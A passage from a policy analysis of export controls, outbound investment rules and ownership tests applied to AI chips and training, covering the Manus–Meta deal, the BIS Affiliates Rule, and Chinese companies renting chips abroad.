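The controls had less effect on people whose careers were in China. By one press count, at least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies were American citizens. Gerald Yin, who founded the equipment maker AMEC after many years in Silicon Valley, was one of them, but AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. The withdrawal did not stop advanced production either. By August 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The withdrawal probably slowed some plants, but its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the accompanying equipment restrictions.

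In May 2025 BIS connected this kind of control to AI training, warning that Americans may need a licence to support the training of a model if they know the model will serve a weapons-of-mass-destruction programme or a military-intelligence user in a country such as China. This control does not stop them from helping with an ordinary commercial training run abroad.

### The US rule on investment abroad

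A company can send money and managerial help abroad without moving staff or equipment. The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in chip, quantum and AI companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It covers new facilities and joint ventures as well as share purchases, so an American company can't avoid it by founding a Chinese developer instead of buying one.

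The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries. The U.S. Treasury Department placed the duty on the American parent, avoiding the approach that failed in *Sensor*. Under its *Actions of a controlled foreign entity*, a U.S. person must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a subsidiary abroad from making an investment that would be illegal for an American. Officials consider whether the parent made compliance agreements with the subsidiary, used its voting rights, trained staff and audited the results. For investments that are legal but notifiable, the parent must file the notice itself.

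A controlled foreign entity is an organisation formed under foreign law that has a US person as its parent. Under the U.S. Treasury Department's *Parent* (2024), a person who holds more than 50 percent of the votes in a company or on its board is its parent. General partners, managing members and investment fund advisers also count as parents, whatever share they hold.

When an American company holds a foreign one through a chain of companies, Treasury calculates its stake according to whether each link is above 50 percent. Suppose an American company holds 60 percent of a Singapore company, which holds 51 percent of a Malaysian one. Because the Singapore company is a subsidiary, Treasury credits the American parent with the full 51 percent and treats it as controlling the Malaysian company, although its economic share is only about 31 percent. If the American company held exactly 50 percent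 of the Singapore company, and that company held 90 percent of the Malaysian one, Treasury would multiply the two figures and get 45 percent, which is below the threshold. A parent could therefore escape the duty by selling a few shares to a friendly partner, while keeping much of its influence, unless it controls the company in another way that the rule covers.

The AI thresholds apply to the work of the Chinese company that receives the investment. Pillsbury, an American law firm, describes the current limits for banned investments, which a proposal from October 2026 would replace.

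| | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI investments banned | Developer trains a system with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 using mainly biological sequence data, or builds it for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Developer works on any AI system |
| AI investments Treasury must hear about | Developer trains a system with more than 10^23 operations, or builds it for certain other sensitive uses | None, because the ban would cover them |
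| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under the Maduro government |
| Foreign subsidiaries | Parent must take all reasonable steps | Same duty |

The proposal implements the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Congress passed on 18 December 2025. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the programme had rested on a presidential order under emergency powers until the Act gave it its own statutory basis. Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final rules, and the current ones apply until then. Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026.

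Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that Treasury proposed dropping the computing thresholds because "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Under the proposal, a company that builds a commercial product on somebody else's model would also count as a developer. This should worry anyone who drafts a cap in FLOP, because a regulator with nearly two years' experience of such thresholds now wants to abandon them. But a ban on investment can be broad because American investors can put their money elsewhere, whereas a state that tried to license every AI system, however small, would probably be overwhelmed.

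Little public evidence shows how well the current rule works. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in roughly 21 months. That could mean investors mostly avoided the covered companies or that some failed to report. Under the proposal, a violation could cost up to twice the transaction's value, and Treasury could force the investor to sell, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

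The rule does not stop an American company from training its own large model abroad. If its Malaysian subsidiary ran a training job of 10^26 operations with no Chinese company involved, neither the subsidiary nor the parent would break the rule. But Congress could use the same legal design for a training cap, requiring every American parent to take all reasonable steps to stop its foreign subsidiaries from exceeding it. If the host country then ordered a subsidiary to finish a run that exceeded the cap, the parent could argue that it had done what it could, which might spare it a penalty but would not stop the run.

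### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

In 2026, China showed how much a home government can do after a company has left. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or travel booking with little supervision. A Beijing company founded in 2022 launched the agent in March 2025. That July, Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and its team left China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026) reports that Manus also closed its services in China but kept some core technical staff.

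On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. Although Manus's address was by then in Singapore and the buyer was American, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would check the deal against Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and investment abroad.

In March, officials called two of Manus's founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, banned the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the order was a single line with no reasons.

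The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment in China for security risks, so Beijing was apparently treating Meta's purchase of a Singapore-based company as an investment in China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* suggests the likely basis was that Manus had built its product in Beijing and Wuhan, and the sale would pass that technology to a foreign buyer. On this reading, Beijing's claim to authority over the deal depended on where the technology came from and what remained in China, so the move to Singapore did not remove it. The government has not published its reasons, so nobody outside it can say how far the claim extends.

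By then the deal had apparently closed. Meta had put Manus's technology into its systems, and Manus's investors had been paid. Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Meta's services are blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers paid Meta about $18 billion in 2024, which may help explain why it didn't fight Beijing's demands.

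Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, and other former shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The company resumed independent operation under its founders on 1 September. China has since lifted the travel bans, and both men attended a product launch in Singapore that month.

On 8 October Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding, at a reported valuation of $4 billion. Lianhe Zaobao reported that the company's overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, but that all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing and Chinese investors now dominate its ownership. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the newspaper that the episode was more a restructuring that tied Manus closer to Beijing than a rebirth. Her view seems right, although the founders kept their company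 and overseas customers.

Singapore did not contest any of this. According to a Caixin headline, its position was that the affair broke no local law and that Singapore respected other countries' security concerns. It had a legal basis to object because the company was headquartered there, but it apparently saw little reason to quarrel with China over an American purchase.

### When each government prevailed

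| Episode | What the home government could reach | What the host did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 1982 | American parents, parts and data | Britain and France ordered delivery | Finished equipment shipped; the US lifted its controls |
| *Sensor*, 1982 | The parent in Texas | A Dutch court ordered delivery | The embargo was no defence |
| Chip plants, 2022 | The engineers and their employers | Could not protect the engineers from US law | Many staff left within days |
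| Manus, 2026 | Founders, remaining staff and technology | Singapore did not object | The sale was reversed |

Only the two 1982 disputes tested a home government's order against a contrary order from the host, and in both the goods were already in Europe. The other two cases show that a home government can be very effective when it controls people or technology and the host doesn't interfere, but not that it would have won against a host determined to resist. If Singapore had ordered Manus to complete the sale, Meta would have faced contradictory orders, but the founders would still have been in China.

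Either the host or the home government could prevail in a dispute over an AI training run. Once the chips, code and data are in a foreign data center, the host can order the operator to finish the run, much as France requisitioned the compressors. The order will achieve less if the run depends on engineers from the home country, or on software that the parent company can switch off remotely, as Dresser did with its database. To keep the work going, the host would need its own staff and a complete local copy of the code before the dispute began.

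Founders can also prepare for such a dispute by starting abroad. Fortune (2026) predicts that some Chinese entrepreneurs will set up in Singapore or the United States from the start, so that they have no Chinese company to move later. Beijing would then have no domestic firm or locally built technology to base its claim on. It could still pressure founders who are Chinese citizens, particularly those who travel to China or have family there.

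## Ownership tests for subsidiaries of restricted firms

The outbound investment rule puts its duties on American parents. The United States can't give orders to a Chinese or Russian parent, so it requires the parent's suppliers to get a licence before they sell. This works only if suppliers can tell which customers belong to the restricted firm. They may struggle if the customer is a new company in Singapore with a different name and several other shareholders.

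### Why a list of names fails

BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them some or all of the goods that US export rules cover. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that a listing used to cover the named company and its branches in the same country, but not a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity. It also didn't cover a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, unless the goods were meant for the listed company itself.

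A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary, which takes a few days in many countries, and have it place the orders. To list the subsidiary, BIS would then have to find it, get a majority vote from a committee of several government departments, and publish another rule. BIS listed Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until March 2025.

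### Three American tests

The US Treasury has dealt with the same problem in financial sanctions for longer. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and companies whose property is "blocked", meaning Americans must freeze it and may not do business with the owner. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), an unlisted company is also blocked if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. The guidance introduced the rule that different owners' stakes are added together, so two blocked persons with 25 percent each are enough. A company that blocked persons control without owning that much is generally not blocked, although OFAC advises caution and may list the company later.

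BIS adopted nearly the same test in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and is now suspended. Under the rule, a foreign company needs the same licences as its owners if companies on the Entity List own at least half of it. Owners on BIS's list of military end-users or under certain Treasury sanctions also count. BIS's rules still apply to goods after they leave the United States, so a Malaysian reseller of American chips has to check its customers' owners just as an exporter in California does.

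The headquarters test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, not on a list of named firms or on ownership percentages. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The test therefore covers a Shenzhen start-up that is not on any US list, as well as its subsidiary in Dublin.

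| Test | What the supplier must find out | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Each owner up the chain, its percentage, and whether it is blocked | Americans may not deal with the company |
| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | The same, checked against more lists | Supplier needs the licences that apply to the owners |
| Headquarters test | Where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Supplier needs a licence for advanced chips |

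Some exporters came to doubt that the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 BIS moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and in May 2025 BIS announced it wouldn't enforce that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the older requirement had never lapsed. "Bona fide" data center operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not explain who counts as a bona fide operator.

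For some chips, the United States is now stricter about Chinese companies' data centers abroad than about those in China. A January 2026 BIS rule let officials consider certain chip exports to China case by case, but kept a presumption of denial for exports elsewhere to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent (Federal Register, 2026). BIS used the headquarters test again in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

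The May guidance defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent". The omission matters little for a large company with a campus in Beijing, but Manus, which is split between Singapore and Beijing, would be a hard case. The test is also harder to apply than it looks. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises chip exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, which is most of the work the percentage tests require.

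### Mixed owners, unknown owners and American subsidiaries

When two listed owners of a company face different restrictions, the Affiliates Rule applies the stricter ones to the company. BIS calls this the rule of most restrictiveness. In BIS's example, Company A owns 35 percent of Company C and needs a licence for every item covered by US export rules, with a presumption that BIS will refuse. Company B owns 15 percent and needs licences for fewer items, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. Together they own 50 percent, so Company C faces the same restrictions as Company A. The result would be the same if Company A owned 15 percent and Company B owned 35 percent.

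The joint company can use an exemption only if both owners have it. The rule also expands the foreign direct product rules, under which BIS claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with American technology. If the two owners are subject to different foreign direct product rules, both rules apply to the joint company. One small but heavily restricted shareholder can make a joint venture much harder to supply, which gives the other shareholders a reason to buy that shareholder out.

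Red Flag 29, a warning sign in BIS's know-your-customer guidance, covers suppliers that know a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much. Before shipping, the supplier must establish the percentage, get a licence or find an exemption that applies. A licence application has to name the listed owner and explain what the supplier did to find out that owner's share. If BIS establishes that listed owners' total share is below half, it returns the application and says that no licence is needed.

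Secrecy about ownership thus counts against the customer, which seems sensible, since the customer is usually the one that can produce the share register. A supplier doesn't gain by not asking who owns the customer, because BIS can penalise it for an unlicensed sale even if it didn't know that the owner was a listed company. Its ignorance may, however, reduce the penalty.

The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, so a listed Chinese firm could still buy chips through a subsidiary incorporated in the United States, even one it wholly owns, and use them in an American data center. The headquarters test leaves a similar gap because it applies only to destinations outside the United States. Treasury's rule has no such exclusion. The gap may be tolerable for a training cap, since officials can inspect chips on American soil. It would be more worrying if the subsidiary bought chips for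 someone else to use abroad, and the supplier would then have to check the foreign recipient.

### Control without a majority in EU and UK law

European sanctions tests also cover who can direct a company. Banks and others use the EU and UK tests to determine whose assets they must freeze, and the tests are not specific to AI chips.

The EU raised the number of companies it treats as owned by sanctioned persons in July 2024. Its guidance had set the threshold at more than 50 percent and changed it to "50% or more", according to Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance* (2024). As DLA Piper (2024) notes, this matches the American test, and the guidance addresses the combined stakes of several sanctioned owners too. Below the threshold, officials look for signs of control, which Mondaq lists:

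- the power to appoint or remove most of the directors
- the right to use all or part of the company's assets
- management of the company as part of a single business, with joint accounts
- the right to exercise a "dominant influence".

Mondaq's *Control based restrictions under Article 2 of Council Regulation (EU)* also lists shared addresses and branding, and transfers or corporate changes made to evade sanctions, as signs of control. A sale that cuts a stake to just below 50 percent could therefore itself be evidence of control.

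The UK threshold is still more than half of the shares or votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board (Kingsley Napley, 2026). An equal joint venture with a sanctioned partner could therefore count as owned by that partner under the EU test but not the UK one. The UK also doesn't normally add different owners' stakes together. According to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation's *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*, it does so if, for example, the owners have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights.

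Under the UK's separate control test, a sanctioned person controls a company if they could get it run as they wish, even if they have never tried. In 2023 the Court of Appeal suggested in *Mints* that, on this wording, President Vladimir Putin might control every company in Russia. A few weeks later, in *Litasco*, a High Court judge took a narrower view and looked for influence that already existed.

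The EU's highest court considered a similar argument in the case of Inter RAO Lietuva, a Lithuanian electricity importer. A Russian energy company whose main shareholders were indirectly state-owned indirectly owned 51 percent of the importer. Lithuanian officials concluded that Putin controlled it. According to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026), the court held that officials need "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence of ownership or control, not just a "link" to a sanctioned person. They may take into account that Russia is "autocratic and oligarchic", but that doesn't prove control by itself. The Lithuanian court must now decide whether the evidence meets this standard.

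A government that wanted to treat every Chinese AI company as an arm of the state would probably have the same difficulty in an EU court. An ownership percentage is easier to prove. Hogan Lovells' *EM System CJEU elaborates on presumption of control of non designated entities* reports an EU court ruling that a 50 percent stake creates a presumption of control, which the company can try to rebut.

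### A worked ownership chain

Suppose two restricted Chinese firms, A and B, own 30 and 20 percent of Holdco, a company incorporated and run in Singapore. Unrelated investors own the other half. Holdco owns 60 percent of Dataco, which wants to buy advanced chips for a data center in Malaysia.

Under the two American percentage tests, Holdco is restricted because A and B together own 50 percent of it (30 plus 20). Dataco is restricted because Holdco, a restricted company, owns more than half of it. As under the outbound investment rule, it doesn't matter that A and B's economic share in Dataco is only 30 percent. But Dataco would be free to buy if Holdco owned only 49 percent of it and no other restricted firm held a stake.

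B then sells 1 percent of Holdco to an investor with no ties to either firm. The two firms' combined stake falls to 49 percent, so Holdco is no longer restricted, and its 60 percent stake no longer makes Dataco restricted. The two firms' economic share in Dataco falls only from 30 percent to 29.4 percent.

The table shows the result of each test before and after the sale, assuming A and B are on whichever list the test uses. In the last column, a shareholders' agreement also lets A choose three of Holdco's five directors.

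| Test | A 30%, B 20% | A 30%, B 19% | A 30%, B 19%, and A picks most of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | Holdco and Dataco blocked | Neither blocked | Neither blocked automatically, but a reason for caution |
| BIS Affiliates Rule, if in force | Both need licences | Neither does | Neither does automatically, but a reason for further checks |
| Headquarters test | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear, since A might count as the ultimate parent |
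| EU sanctions | Presumed covered | Not covered without evidence of control | Covered |
| UK sanctions | Not covered without a joint arrangement or control | Same | Covered |

The headquarters test works poorly for Holdco because it does not add up the stakes of two Chinese minority owners, and neither A nor B looks like a parent in the ordinary sense. The test would clearly cover Holdco if the company's managers actually worked in Shenzhen, or if A alone held a large majority.

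Suppose A has no board seats but signs a contract to run the Malaysian data center and use all its chips for ten years. The contract doesn't change the ownership percentages used in the American test. Under the EU's guidance, a right to use the company's assets is a sign of control, so the contract might be enough to establish it, though an ordinary short rental presumably wouldn't be. For an offshore training run, such a contract may matter more than the shares, since A needs the chips and has little use for Dataco's dividends. Even under the American rules, a supplier can't ignore the contract, because BIS expects suppliers to make sure that the goods aren't destined for the listed owner.

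### Sales that end just below the line

The best-documented case of a stake falling below 50 percent comes from financial sanctions. In April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska, his holding company En+, and the aluminium producer Rusal, which En+ controlled. It lifted the sanctions on the two companies in January 2019, after Deripaska had reduced his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to about 45 percent. He also had to accept a limit on his votes and a board with a majority of independent directors. Treasury could insist on these conditions because it had listed both companies by name. An unlisted subsidiary generally needs no permission, and falls outside the rule once a genuine sale brings the combined stake of sanctioned owners below 50 percent.

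Treasury has acted against arrangements that changed ownership only formally. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead, Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three enforcement actions and concludes that the ownership percentage is now only "a first line of inquiry". In one, the sanctioned Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov did not formally own the property. Treasury instead relied on his past role in business decisions and his representatives' continuing involvement.

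Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, about eighteen months after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei said it kept no shares, and Honor was soon buying American chips again. Some members of Congress still wanted BIS to list Honor because they doubted that the new owners were independent, a question that a shareholder register can't settle.

There is very little evidence that companies restructured in response to the Affiliates Rule itself, which was in force for only six weeks. A company that wanted to reduce a stake quietly would also have no reason to announce why.

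### What firms say about the burden

BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to produce 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. It estimated about half an hour per application and 15 hours per appeal, or roughly 645 hours of paperwork in total. That total excludes the expensive part of compliance, finding out who owns each customer. Suppliers could previously check names against a government database, the Consolidated Screening List. BIS acknowledged that this list would no longer be complete and that private companies' owners could be hard to trace.

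In *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*, ArentFox Schiff called the new duty to investigate owners "eye-popping". Law firms sell advice on such rules, so they have some interest in making them sound difficult. BIS answered that exporters should already be doing this work for Treasury's rule and can buy ownership data from screening companies. That is a fair point for a bank or a large chip maker, but less convincing for a small reseller that has never dealt with anyone linked to a sanctioned party.

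Control tests seem to be worse. In February 2026 the British government asked firms about its own control test. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) says industry had reported extra costs and legal risk from having to judge whether someone could control a company without actively doing so. OFSI received 42 responses. *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that firms found these judgements costly to make on limited information, and that problems arose most often with Russian cases, state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. A Chinese AI developer with state investors would fit that description fairly well.

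### The Affiliates Rule in the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule soon became part of a larger dispute between the United States and China. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced wide new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The controls included China's own 50 percent rule for subsidiaries of foreign companies it had listed. On 30 October the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. According to Mondaq, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions.

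The rule had by then contributed to a crisis in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. According to Dutch court papers, American officials said in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government took powers over the company on 30 September, citing poor management and the risk of losing its technology. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers warned of shortages. The rule was only part of the cause, since much of the crisis concerned Nexperia's own management. But the episode suggests how disruptive an automatic test can be when it suddenly covers an established business.

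The suspension began on 10 November 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed all the rule's changes, including Red Flag 29, and scheduled their automatic return a year later. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), published on 23 November, gives the same date, and there was no sign of a further change by the end of that month.

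The trade was valuable to the United States, whose manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths. The Entity List stayed in place, but listed firms could again get around it through their subsidiaries. BIS had justified the rule as necessary to protect national security, and that claim is harder to make to allies and courts once the government has suspended the rule in exchange for minerals. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* predicts that the rule will remain a negotiating tool, so the government could extend the suspension again or abruptly restore the rule.

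If the rule comes back in January 2027, listed companies will also have known the exact threshold for more than fifteen months, which is ample time to sell a few percent of a subsidiary. Exporters have to decide whether to pay for ownership checks they may never need, although a former BIS official says major companies are already updating their contracts.

The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for most other goods, because the truce never covered the headquarters test and BIS restated that test while the Affiliates Rule was suspended. A listed Chinese firm's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore still can't buy these chips without a licence, although it can buy many other American goods that its parent can't. A treaty that caps AI training would probably be safer with the ownership test in its text, so that one government couldn't suspend the test alone in return for a concession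 on something else.

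## Chinese companies training models on rented chips outside China

A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced AI chips, but according to Tan, it could still legally rent them from a Malaysian or Japanese company in May 2026. US export rules mostly applied to sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and renting out a chip doesn't involve moving it.

### The 2009 opinion and the chip controls

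In October 2008 a company asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the export rules covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also reasoned that the provider would not normally be the exporter of results that a customer took abroad, and that a customer outside the United States could not be the exporter either, because the rules defined an exporter as a person in the United States.

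Under the opinion, a provider could still need a licence to send a customer restricted software or unpublished instructions. Americans also needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But the company had told BIS that it couldn't see what its customers ran, and a provider in that position would rarely know enough for this restriction to apply.

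US law had already restricted remote use of some computers, but BIS set that limit aside for practical reasons. One licence exemption let exporters ship powerful computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud that spread jobs over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given customer was using.

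When a company asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) reaffirmed its earlier position, according to Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014). But the law firm warned that some common practices of cloud providers could still bring them under the export rules. None of this caused much concern at the time, because few people expected rented computers to matter to national security.

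The chip controls of October 2022 did not change that position. They required a licence to send advanced chips to China, which cut off the supply of Nvidia's A100 and H100, according to Asia Times. A year later BIS added the A800 and H800, extended the licence requirement to more countries, and introduced the headquarters test. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Japan were not among the added countries, so a cloud company owned in one of them could generally buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

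This also weakened BIS's power, which Tan describes, to restrict remote use through conditions on export licences. If a sale to a Malaysian cloud company needed no licence, BIS could not attach conditions to it. BIS had more control over sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which did need licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Companies based in 18 allied countries, including Japan, could have avoided the licence by making certain promises. One was not to rent any company based outside the United States and those allies enough computing power to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer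 keeps private) using more than 10^26 operations.

Most other countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, would have had a cap on chip imports. BIS set the cap for each country through 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A data center company could have received a larger allowance of its own if it passed a security review.

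The AI Diffusion Rule would also have covered the trained model. If a company used controlled chips abroad to train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations, the weights would have come under US export law, and BIS would normally have refused a licence to send them to China. A cloud provider that helped with such a run would have had to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. The rule exempted models with published weights, so Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, could have trained one in Malaysia, published it, and downloaded it in Hangzhou.

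The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the requirements as stifling. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS had not yet published a formal notice, so the rule remained in the regulations, although officials had instructions not to enforce it.

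On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a narrower warning, *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It covered suppliers that sell chips to cloud companies, cloud companies that let new customers use chips they already have, and Americans who support a training run. Any of them might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese company would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS added that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for such work even if the company had broken no US rule.

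Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advised treating any model training for a Chinese customer as a warning sign that called for further checks. But the rental could go ahead if those checks showed that the model was an ordinary chatbot.

### H200 sales to China

The reason for going abroad changed somewhat in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they would refuse exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began to judge each application on its merits. The chips had to have a TPP below 21,000. The rule also had these conditions, among others:

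- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote access.
- The exporter had to list remote users from China and seven other places.

BIS was therefore willing to regulate chip rental when it could do so through a licence. Licence conditions limited who could remotely use H200s in China, but faster chips in Malaysia usually had no such limits.

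In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Such sales also gave Chinese companies less reason to rent H200s abroad, since they might now be able to own them at home. But the rule didn't cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so companies that wanted those still had to rent them abroad. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has more than twice the H200's total processing performance (TPP).

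China's own policy also limited the effect of the H200 decision. According to Asia Times, Chinese authorities responded by asking large technology companies to consider domestic chips first. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sales, and by March it had also arranged to use a very large cluster in Malaysia.

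### Who rented what

Five arrangements are public in some detail.

| Place and date of report | Chips | Owner | Renter | What crossed the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, June 2025 | About 300 servers | Apparently the data center | Unnamed Chinese company | Data and results on hard drives, and four engineers |
| Indonesia, November 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwells | Indosat, a telecom company | INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Presumably data, code and results, over a network |
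| Southeast Asia, chiefly Singapore and Malaysia, November 2025 | Number not public | Non-Chinese data center companies | Alibaba and ByteDance | Training data that may leave China, and the finished models |
| Japan, December 2025 | 15,000 B200s | Datasection, a Japanese cloud company | Tencent | Presumably data, code and results, over a network |
| Malaysia, March 2026 | About 36,000 B200s | Apparently Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company | ByteDance | Presumably data, code and results, over a network |

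In the most detailed case, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* investigation *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), four engineers flew from Beijing in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video in total, which the engineers loaded onto servers their employer had rented at a Malaysian data center. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives the total as 4.8 petabytes, apparently because it counted 80 terabytes for each drive. The lower figure is much more plausible, since it works out at a little over one terabyte per drive.

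According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers carried the drives because transferring the data over the internet would have been slow and might have attracted attention. Secrecy may have mattered more than speed, since an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second business connection could have moved 80 terabytes in about a week.

Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes the investigation on how the Chinese company hid its identity. In July 2024 the company had used the same data center through a Singapore subsidiary. After Nvidia and its dealers began auditing chip users more strictly, the data center asked the company late that year to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results.

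The company probably didn't need this disguise under US law, because the rental was apparently legal whoever the customer was. It seems to have used the disguise to get past a supplier's private checks. The case is therefore an awkward mix of arbitrage and concealment, and it suggests that a chip maker's audits can deter some customers even where the law doesn't.

The *Wall Street Journal* also reported the Indonesian arrangement. Indosat bought the servers from Aivres, an American company part-owned by Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The sale illustrates the gap the Affiliates Rule leaves for companies incorporated in the United States. Tan writes that INF Tech used the chips to train AI for finance and science.

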